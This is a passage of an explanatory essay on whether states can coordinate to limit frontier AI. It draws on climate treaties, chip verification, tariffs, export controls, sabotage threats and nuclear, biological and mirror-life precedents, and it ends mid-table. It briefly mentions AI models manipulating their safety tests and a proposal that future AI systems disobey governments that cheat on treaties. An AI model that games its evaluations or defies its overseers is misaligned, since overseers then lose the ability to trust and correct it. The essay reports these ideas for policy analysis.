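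An AI agreement would need to compensate far fewer countries for holding back than a climate agreement would, but those countries may find the promise of compensation harder to believe. Suppose a country values its own AI programme at 3, and a leading country offers it benefits worth 5 to give the programme up. If the leader might break its promise and provide nothing, the country should accept only if it is more than 60% sure of getting the benefits. The promised $100 billion in climate finance arrived late, which gives countries some reason for doubt. A country that dominated the world through AI would have even less reason to keep its promises than the climate donors had.

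Sharing something at the start would help, but it is hard to find the right thing to share. A country that receives advanced chips can rely on keeping them, but it could use them to build dangerous systems. Access to an AI system in the leader's data centres is safer, but the leader can withdraw that access at any time. Countries that accepted it might come to depend on the country they feared would dominate them.

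Sharing AI's gains unconditionally could even weaken support for restraint. In Jones's model, the poorer person opposed using AI when it brought them 4% annual growth but supported it at 10%. Countries that expect a large share of the gains may therefore want AI to advance faster. Payments would encourage restraint only if they were conditional on it.

It is also hard to see how the United States and China could compensate each other. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes how their rivalry influences the spread of AI's benefits to the rest of the world. Either government might offer other countries access to its AI systems to win allies. But neither is likely to give up its own programme in return for access to its rival's systems, so a deal between them would probably have to be based on mutual limits.

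## Can promises be checked and enforced?

Governments can check promises about emissions well enough for climate policy, because cheating usually comes to light within a few years and does little harm in the meantime. They could also track most of the chips that frontier AI needs, but they can't yet verify what those chips are doing, and they might have to catch cheating within months. Enforcement is difficult for both problems. Tariffs could do a lot to enforce climate promises if large economies were willing to use them, but they would hardly deter a government that expected AI to make it dominant.

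### How governments count emissions

Governments calculate most CO2 emissions by multiplying the amount of each fuel burned by its carbon content, rather than measuring the gas as it leaves the chimney. Members of the Paris Agreement report the results at least every two years. Experts review the reports under the agreement, and other governments can compare them with energy statistics, since most fuel appears in sales and customs records. For example, one country's coal exports should match the imports that other countries record from it.

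These checks are slow and sometimes reveal large errors. In 2015 China revised its statistics to show that it had been burning up to 17% more coal a year than it had reported. Methane is harder to count because much of it leaks from wells, mines and pipelines. Satellites can now spot the largest leaks, but the International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the energy industry's methane emissions were about 80% higher than governments had reported.

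Scientists can also sample the air to detect violations. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that the Montreal Protocol bans, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 most of the increase had disappeared. The illegal production had gone unnoticed for years, but it only slightly delayed the recovery of the ozone layer.

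A year of cheating on CO2 would also do little damage. Suppose China, the largest emitter, secretly exceeded its promised fossil CO2 emissions for 2026 by 10%, or about 1.2 billion tonnes. The IPCC estimates that each trillion tonnes of CO2 warms the world by about 0.45°C, so the excess would add roughly 0.0005°C. Other countries would have years to notice and demand larger cuts in return.

Detection has therefore not been the main obstacle to climate agreements. According to Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Canada's own government predicted in 2005 that the country would exceed its Kyoto limit by 45%. Nobody could prevent the overshoot, even though everybody could see it coming.

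### Following the chips

An agreement on frontier AI would probably limit the use of chips, because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides checking such an agreement into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure registered data centres follow the rules.

New chips are the easiest to track. Inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a registered data centre, and members could halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Finding existing chips is harder. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15%. Governments should be able to do better, since Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large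 sites. If governments tracked every new chip from then on, they would need to do most of this search only once.

The largest data centres are hard to hide. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, notes in Persuasion that they use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. He argues that governments could therefore enforce a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But he says they may have only a few years to start, because better methods keep reducing the number of chips developers need. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two tasks do, because small sites look much like ordinary buildings.

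### What are the chips doing?

A satellite image of a data centre does not show whether its chips are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well states could verify several kinds of agreement, immediately and after five years of serious effort.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years' effort? |
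|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, although most other methods need years of research. In the meantime, a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors to confirm that the chips stay off. This needs very little new technology, but it would leave companies with billions of dollars' worth of idle equipment.

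Inspectors could check for violations without understanding everything a data centre does. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a country shows that it has too little unexplained chip time for a violation. Suppose a country has a million chips and can account for 98% of their use over a year, leaving 20,000 chip-years unexplained. A forbidden training run that needs 100,000 chips for three months would take 25,000 chip-years, so the country cannot have carried it out. But if a better method halved the computing needed, the run would take only 12,500 chip-years, and inspectors would have to account for more than 98.75% of the chips' use to rule it out.

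Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could learn things that cameras and chip counts would miss, such as whether a new model tries to manipulate its safety tests. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for such evaluators. But Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that they solve the problem of verification within a company, not between rival states. An evaluator at one American company cannot assure the Chinese government that no other American laboratory is working in secret. Harack and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty with verification, because it is much harder for a country to show that it doesn't have something than to show that it does.

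### Algorithms, copied models and small laboratories

Some of the most important things in AI leave little physical trace. A better training method may be a short piece of code, or an idea that researchers take with them to their next job. A finished model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which someone can copy without changing the original. Inspectors might therefore confirm that a company has stopped training new models but still not know who else has a copy of its latest one.

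Small biology laboratories are even harder to monitor. A team altering a dangerous virus may use the same equipment as a team developing a vaccine, and neither needs a large building or an unusual amount of electricity. The ban on biological weapons has no inspection system, partly because inspectors might learn the trade secrets of ordinary biotechnology companies.

### How quickly must governments act?

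Nuclear inspectors have to consider a country's "breakout time", which is roughly how long it would need to build a bomb. If inspections are less frequent than that, it could have a bomb before anyone noticed. More generally, an agreement is safe only if

D + R < T

where D is the time it takes to detect a violation, R is the time it takes to respond, and T is the time before the violation causes harm that nobody can undo. Suppose that a country could train a forbidden AI system in six months. If inspectors needed three months to discover the project and governments then argued for four months about what to do, they would be a month too late. With emissions, T is usually decades.

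Nobody knows T for frontier AI, and it probably gets shorter as the technology improves. The harm from a contagious organism could begin with a single accident on the day someone makes it. There might then be no time to respond, and governments would have to prevent the work from starting.

Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on early warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If the signs appeared, developers would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work before the dangerous ability arrived. This would give governments more time, but it would cause some unnecessary pauses, and a country ahead in the race would be tempted to dispute the signs.

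### Can a pact work without trust?

Wagman argues that the United States and China could keep to an agreement without trusting each other, if cheating were sufficiently likely to come to light and sufficiently costly. The payoffs in the race between two rivals (3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone and 2 for mutual racing, before counting any catastrophe) show how likely and how costly. Suppose that inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat in time. If they do, the other side races too, and the cheat also pays a penalty of F. Keeping the agreement is better when

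3 > 4(1 − d) + (2 − F)d

which means when d is above 1/(2 + F). With no penalty, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching the cheat. With a penalty of 2, a chance above 25% is enough. Fairly unreliable inspections could therefore sustain an agreement between governments that expected each other to cheat if they could.

But the result depends on how much a cheat could gain. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would need a more than 70% chance of catching a cheat, even with the penalty. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) considers the possible gain from cheating so large that any treaty on superintelligence looks unstable. He suggests a public agreement that future AI systems should deny cheats their reward. This might make some governments hesitate, but only if they expected their own AI to disobey them.

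The main objection to Wagman's argument is that inspections expose secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this is why arms control agreements have been scarce throughout history. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a country is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy to attack it. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would reveal how his security services worked. Similarly, a complete list of the data centres an army relies on would help an enemy to bomb them. Companies would also worry about losing trade secrets to competitors.

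Emissions reports raise this problem much less, because most governments publish their energy statistics anyway. The main exception is military emissions, which many countries report only in part or not at all. By one estimate, armed forces produce about 5.5% of the world's emissions. Climate policy can tolerate a gap of that size, but an AI agreement that exempted military data centres might miss the most dangerous projects.

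Computer scientists may be able to reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Under one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, a data centre would produce a short code from the data used in each computation. The code would not reveal the data, but it would change if the data were altered. The country being inspected would later bring the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had jointly built and guarded. Computers there would check that the data matched the code and that the computation had followed the rules, then release only the results of these checks.

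Some methods of checking promises about AI already work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran code on one another's private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks existing tools are probably good enough for commercial models, but warns that they weren't designed to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes pilot projects at two companies, one of which has a government-funded team trying to defeat its equipment. Both companies stand to gain if the technology succeeds, so the results of those attacks will be better evidence than the companies' own confidence.

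Rivals could at least develop verification tools together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verification research may suit cooperation better than safety research that could reveal secrets or make a rival's AI more capable.

### Tariffs and climate clubs

Trade penalties, like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, work best when the countries that impose them gain from doing so. Barrett gives the example of the tariffs the United States placed on imported steel in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them and allowed the European Union to retaliate. The EU chose politically sensitive targets, such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state both parties hoped to win in the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the tariffs before the EU had to act.

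In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) modelled whether tariffs on outsiders would lead 15 countries and regions to join his proposed climate club. Without a tariff, none of them joins. If the club's carbon price were $25 a tonne and all the other rich countries were members, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining with no tariff in place, but would gain $44.1 billion if the tariff were 4%. Much of this gain comes from the tariffs it could charge the remaining outsiders, so the incentive would shrink as the club grew.

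With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff is enough to secure all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff secures nearly all of them. At $100, many countries would rather pay the tariff than cut their emissions, and not every country joins even when the tariff is 10%. Nordhaus estimates that a worldwide price of $50 would have cut emissions by 36%, and a price of $100 by 72%. Modest tariffs could therefore support much deeper cuts than Kyoto did, but eliminating emissions entirely would also require cheaper technology.

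Nordhaus assumes that countries outside a climate club do not retaliate against its tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, doubt that outsiders would keep a promise not to retaliate, since countries hold back from tariffs mainly because they expect others to respond in kind. If retaliation is possible, linking trade to climate policy produces a stag hunt at best. A club with enough members can bring in the remaining countries, but one with too few may start a trade war.

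In one experiment, groups of five students could vote to make the benefits of trade depend on contributions to a public good. Under one rule, a single vote was enough to link the two, and nobody then had to contribute. Under a second rule, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile, and those players had to contribute. When the gains from trade were relatively small, all 20 groups tried linking under the single-vote rule, but fewer than half made it work, and those that failed rarely recovered. Only three quarters of the groups tried it under the second rule, but all of those succeeded. A climate club would therefore be safer if it started with enough committed members, as the Montreal Protocol did, than if one country imposed tariffs and hoped that others would follow.

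The European Union has begun with a milder measure, a carbon border charge on imports such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. It has applied since January 2026 and will take full effect by 2034. Importers pay for the CO2 released in making the goods, at the price European producers pay, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. If a foreign factory does not supply verified figures, the EU uses a default value, which is only approximate but avoids the need to find out how much coal went into a steel beam.

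The charge gives other governments a reason to set their own carbon price. At €80 a tonne, a steelmaker that emits two tonnes of CO2 for each tonne of steel would owe the EU €160 for every tonne of steel it sold there. If its own government charged the same carbon price, that government would collect the money instead. Turkey, which exports a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to create a carbon market. But the charge applies only to what a country sells to Europe, and most power stations and cars serve people at home. As Barrett argued long before the charge existed, a border tax of this kind mainly stops factories from moving abroad, and countries can still free ride.

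Tariffs would be a much weaker threat in an AI race than in climate policy. In Nordhaus's example, a 4% tariff costs the United States $15.6 billion a year if it stays out of the climate club, about 0.1% of its economy at the time. A government that expected AI to bring it lasting dominance would gladly pay that. Trade penalties could still influence countries that want AI mainly for its economic benefits, and so help extend to them an agreement that the leading powers had already made.

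### Withholding chips

Export controls are more relevant to AI than to climate change because they limit countries' ability to break an agreement as well as punish those that do. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Climate policy has no good equivalent, because other countries can't easily cut off the coal supply of a country that mines its own, and refusing to sell it solar panels would increase its emissions.

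Export controls have important limits as a way to enforce a treaty. They may work too slowly to stop a violation, because a country can keep using the chips it already has for years. They also encourage the target to build its own chip industry. And the current controls give China no reason to keep a promise about AI safety, because keeping it would not get the controls lifted. The United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections, but it would then lose some of the lead it wanted to protect.

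China also could not cut off American chips in the same way, because the companies that control the chip supply chain are in the United States or in places friendly to it. But China dominates the processing of rare earth metals, which many advanced industries need, and it restricted exports of some of them in 2025. Each side can therefore do the other serious economic harm, but neither could be sure of stopping an AI project that the other was determined to pursue.

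### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a harsher kind of enforcement. It argues that a major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, perhaps with a covert cyberattack and, if that failed, by attacking power plants or data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and recommends that governments make the threat clear and keep data centres away from cities.

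Threatening sabotage has some advantages over a treaty. It requires no trust or signatures, and it directly reduces the reward for racing. In the race between two rivals, a country that raced alone would do better to hold back if sabotage had a better than even chance of leaving it with 2 instead of 4. The threat might also persuade both sides to negotiate. Nobody could credibly make a similar threat over climate change, because no single coal plant does enough harm to be worth a war.

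But the threat of sabotage is much less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim retaliates afterwards. A government using sabotage would have to act before its rival succeeded, relying on intelligence about research that is hard to observe and without knowing where the dangerous threshold lies. If it waited too long, the rival might already have finished and copied the system. Even a successful attack might only delay the project, and it could lead to a war between nuclear powers.

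False alarms are another serious danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a government wrongly concludes that its rival is about to succeed. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 40%. A government can't undo a missile strike the way it can lift a mistaken tariff. Inspections would make these mistakes less likely, but countries that expect sabotage have more reason to keep inspectors away from their data centres.

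## What do nuclear weapons, biological weapons and mirror life show?

States have accepted limits on dangerous technologies several times, but mostly when powerful countries had to give up little. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to put atomic energy under international control. They later agreed to narrower treaties that let them keep their bombs, and to a ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. Scientists have so far held back from creating mirror life, which nobody can yet make or profit from. The leaders in frontier AI stand to gain far more from it than they would from mirror life, so the early nuclear years are probably the closer precedent.

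| Technology | Was the harm visible? | Who had to show restraint? | Who gained most from restraint? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1946 | Yes | Two powers | Everyone, but neither leader saw it that way | No agreement |
| Nuclear weapons, since 1963 | Yes | Two powers, then about 40 states able to build a bomb | States that already had the bomb | Mostly, but limits on the largest arsenals ended in 2026 |
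| Biological weapons | Hardly | A few large military programmes | States with nuclear weapons | Not in the Soviet Union |
| Mirror life | No | A few laboratories and funders | Everyone | So far, without a real test |
| Solar geoengineering | No | Any state with enough aircraft | Countries that want less cooling than others | So far, with little agreement |

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer finished a plan for the US State Department. They did not think inspections alone could stop countries from building bombs, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant and supply fuel for civilian power stations. It would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country could seize them all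 if the system broke down.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the UN in June, made its terms much tougher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until a later stage. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what the Soviets had and then withdraw.

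The Soviet counter-proposal was just as one-sided. It required countries to destroy all atomic bombs within three months, when only the United States had any, and left each country to punish its own violators. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Together the two powers had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

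The failure of the Baruch Plan is strong evidence that a visible danger is not enough to make countries coordinate. People had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city, and the public and many scientists supported international control. Policymaking was also confused. One American war plan from January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. The consultants had relied on treating nuclear fuel to make it hard to use in a weapon, but the method later proved unworkable.

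Zaidi and Dafoe doubt, however, that better preparation would have saved the plan. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb. American officials wanted their own bombs to protect Europe from the larger Soviet army, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state. Both governments may also have preferred winning the race to mutual restraint, and if they did, no assurance could have helped.

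### What changed after 1946

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had large nuclear arsenals and were frightened by the dangers. Fallout from an American test in 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and researchers later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to war. The following summer, after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, they and Britain agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

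The treaty succeeded partly because it left out underground tests, the hardest issue to settle. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to check for them, and the Soviet Union offered three. Each side could detect the tests that the treaty did ban from outside its rival's territory. Both could also keep improving their weapons, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

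The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required even less of the leading powers. It let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members had to agree not to build one and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear materials.

A simple example shows why other countries might accept such an unequal deal. Suppose each of three neighbours values having its own bomb at 4 but loses 3 for each neighbour that has one. If all three build bombs, each ends up with −2, whereas each would have 0 if they all abstained. But each gains 4 by building one, whatever the others do. Now suppose an ally promises to protect each country, which reduces the value of its own bomb to 1, and countries that abstain get help with nuclear power worth 2. Each country is now better off abstaining.

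In a draft paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) give this exchange of technology for restraint some of the credit for the treaty's success. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. They also consider whether a leader in AI would keep paying others to hold back. In their model, a leader has no reason to keep sending money to a rival that can no longer catch up. Sharing technology keeps the rival close enough to resume the race, so the leader has to honour the deal. When the prize is large, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

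Sharing technology also has dangers. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Inspectors also failed to discover Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments responded by giving inspectors wider powers. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but the country still left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries had more than a decade's warning but could not agree on a response that worked.

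*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about the Baruch Plan and AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The nuclear record supports this. Governments had time to move from the ambitious plan to more modest ones, even though the number of bombs grew several hundredfold in the meantime, but a similar delay with AI might be fatal.

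### US–Russian arms control in 2026

The two largest nuclear powers began to limit their arsenals by treaty in 1972, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. Their last remaining treaty, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers until it expired on 5 February 2026. *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both countries said they still kept to the limits, so the treaty may have restrained them for a few years without inspections.

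Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said both sides wanted talks as soon as possible. Nearly eight months later, talks on a replacement had not begun, and a Kremlin spokesman complained that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

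Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no date for it and did not mention treaty negotiations, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration. They repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 summit statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that the 1985 declaration helped prepare the way for major treaties in 1987 and 1991. The new one could also lead to treaties, but there is little sign of that yet.

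Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* puts China's arsenal at just over 600 warheads and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each (about 4,000 without retired warheads). China therefore says the other two should make large cuts first. Developing countries made much the same argument about emissions before Kyoto, and the United States rejected both arguments.

A third nuclear power makes agreement harder even if everyone is sincere. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States. If China has 600 and Russia 1,550, the United States needs 2,150. Russia then builds up to 2,150, so the United States needs 2,750, and so on. No pair of numbers satisfies both countries as long as China has any warheads. Russia also wants to count British and French weapons, according to Fox News' *No limits,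 no inspections* (2026).

### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The US military doubted the weapons' usefulness in battle, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The United States also had good reason to discourage a weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could afford.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and nearly 190 countries have joined. But it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

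In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) argues that the bans on biological and chemical weapons were relatively easy to agree on because some powerful countries thought they had better weapons, which also made them worry less about cheating. Chemical weapons seemed more useful on the battlefield than biological ones, and the convention banning them, unlike the one banning biological weapons, provides for inspections. This suggests that countries insist on verification when a weapon is valuable, which is also when they are least willing to give it up.

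The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, and it prepared anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but outsiders learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The Soviet Union had therefore broken the convention for almost two decades without any serious penalty.

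Governments then spent more than six years trying to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Trump told the UN in 2025 that his government would lead an effort to use AI to verify compliance with the convention.

Trager still thinks the ban has been useful. Syria is the only country that has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists can't admit to working on them, which makes it harder to recruit people. Trager concedes that nobody can be certain what countries would have built without the convention. The US government believes that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes, so the fact that countries rarely claim to have these weapons is weak evidence of compliance. The convention has probably done more to make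 the weapons disreputable than to stop a determined government. Disrepute may be enough to limit a weapon that most armies do not want, but it would not be enough for frontier AI.

### Stopping before mirror life exists

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms make their proteins from left-handed building blocks and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either.

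In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and might spread through ecosystems worldwide. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article. They thought making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. The group included two Nobel laureates and researchers who had hoped to create mirror cells, among them Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that work.

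Scientists discussed the warning at several meetings in 2025, including ones in Paris, Manchester and Asilomar, where biologists had debated recombinant DNA 50 years earlier. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The recommendation does not bind any government, and researchers still disagree about where research should stop. Some want to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it could produce long-lasting medicines. Others think building one would be a dangerous step towards a living mirror cell.

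The harm from mirror life is even less visible than the harm from AI, but not creating it means giving up very little. Chemists can already make small mirror molecules for medicine without creating an organism, no company earns money from mirror bacteria, and no army relies on them.

Early restraint does not always last. As Trager notes, governments agreed in 1899 not to drop bombs from balloons. That ban was only for five years, and several major powers refused to join when it was renewed in 1907. Within a few years, air forces were bombing enemy troops from aeroplanes. A 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers has held up much better, but such lasers were never likely to decide a war. Restraint on mirror life will not be seriously tested until somebody can make it and has a reason to.

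Political scientist Matthew Rendall describes the general difficulty in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a history of how the atomic bomb became permanent. When a technology is new, people disagree about whether it is dangerous. By the time they agree, governments and armies have come to depend on it. Biologists may have avoided this with mirror life by reaching broad agreement early. There is no such agreement about AI, and its developers already have a lot to lose.

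### Solar geoengineering and the free driver

Solar geoengineering, the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, would let one country cool the whole planet by spraying reflective particles from aircraft. Unlike emissions cuts, it would work without other countries' help. One 2018 estimate put the cost at a little over $2 billion a year for the first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford.

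Martin Weitzman called this the "free driver" problem. The country that wants the most cooling can provide it, and the others have to live with the result. Suppose five countries want to cool the planet by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5°C, and each loses one point for every degree the outcome differs from its preference. If any country can act alone, the planet cools by 1.5°C and the combined loss is 4.8 points. If they agree to follow the middle preference, 0.4°C, the loss falls to 1.9.

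Weitzman proposed that countries vote on cooling, and that more cooling require a supermajority if too much is worse than too little. If an extra degree harms a country that does not want it three times as much as it benefits one that does, more cooling is worthwhile only if more than three quarters of countries favour it. In the example, four of the five countries want at least 0.2°C of cooling, so they would stop there.

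A small country would find it hard to act against the wishes of a great power, because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two and planes would have to keep replacing them for decades, in full view of everyone. The free driver would therefore probably be a large country or have the support of one. Governments have done little to prepare for this. Members of the UN's biodiversity convention agreed on a non-binding call for restraint in 2010, but countries failed to agree on a common approach at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and 2024. Mexico announced a national ban in 2023 after an American start-up released balloons containing sulphur dioxide there.

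Rendall worries that solar geoengineering could become locked in as nuclear weapons did. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, he imagines governments using it to hide warming while they keep emitting greenhouse gases. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights needed to maintain it, much of the hidden warming would arrive within a few years. Each government might think this unlikely to happen during its own time in office and leave the problem to the next. Although solar geoengineering is part of climate policy, coordinating on it therefore has more in common with coordinating on AI than with cutting emissions.

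### Sears on great power rivalry

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against threats to humanity. Its abstract appears in a tribute, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Sears argued that leaders can present a danger either as a threat to humanity, which calls for joint restraint, or as a reason to protect their own nation from a rival. The great powers decide which description is adopted, since no world authority can act for everyone. They compete when they fear a rival more than the danger itself.

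According to Sears, whether states cooperate or compete depends on three things: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat. In 1946 all three favoured competition. The balance was shifting, the American military wanted to keep the bomb, and neither Truman nor Stalin fully accepted the case for international control. Sears also studied the Biological Weapons Convention and AI in detail.

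*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies Sears's work to AI, lists ten cases that Sears considered. Four were at least partly successful: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. The essay criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner for describing advanced AI as a contest that America must win, because a government that believes this may start a race even if it has no real competitor.

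Sears explains the failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 well, but rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on biological weapons during the Cold War. They were more evenly matched by then, which fits the argument about the balance of power, but those treaties also required much less of them than the Baruch Plan would have. The argument may be partly circular too, since a successful treaty consists largely of agreement among the great powers.

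### How far a few cases can go

The ten cases are far from independent, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern climate change. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the 1946 negotiations are a single observation. One large shock might have changed the result, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. They recommend studying how people made decisions during the negotiations instead of treating the outcome as proof of anything.

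The choice of cases also limits what they can show. Historians write more about famous technologies and dramatic negotiations than about weapons that armies quietly abandoned or proposals that nobody took up. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, complain that researchers have generally neglected failed attempts to have a danger treated as a shared security problem. Mirror life is in the sample because scientists raised the alarm, so it provides little evidence about how often they notice such dangers in time.

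Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in ways that make them easier to control. Their danger is easy to understand, governments ran the early programmes, and inspectors can track uranium. A country that can survive an attack and still retaliate gains little from more warheads, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops bringing an advantage. But they think today's great powers know more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and have less to fight over.

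Nobody knows how much luck was involved in avoiding a full nuclear war. If the risk of such a war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the last 80 years would have been 45%. If the risk had been 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding one would have been 92%. The absence of such a war is only about twice as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, so it is weak evidence that the treaties have made the world safe.

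## How far have states got on AI risk?

Governments now talk regularly about extreme AI risks, but no international agreement obliges anyone to limit frontier AI. The United States and China have promised only to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions, and have published few details of either promise. This is a fairly quick start compared with early climate diplomacy. But AI has improved so much since the first summit in 2023 that governments are probably further behind the problem than when they began.

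### From Bletchley to the United Nations

The table lists the main international steps, starting with those that demand the most.

| Step | What it obliges anyone to do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
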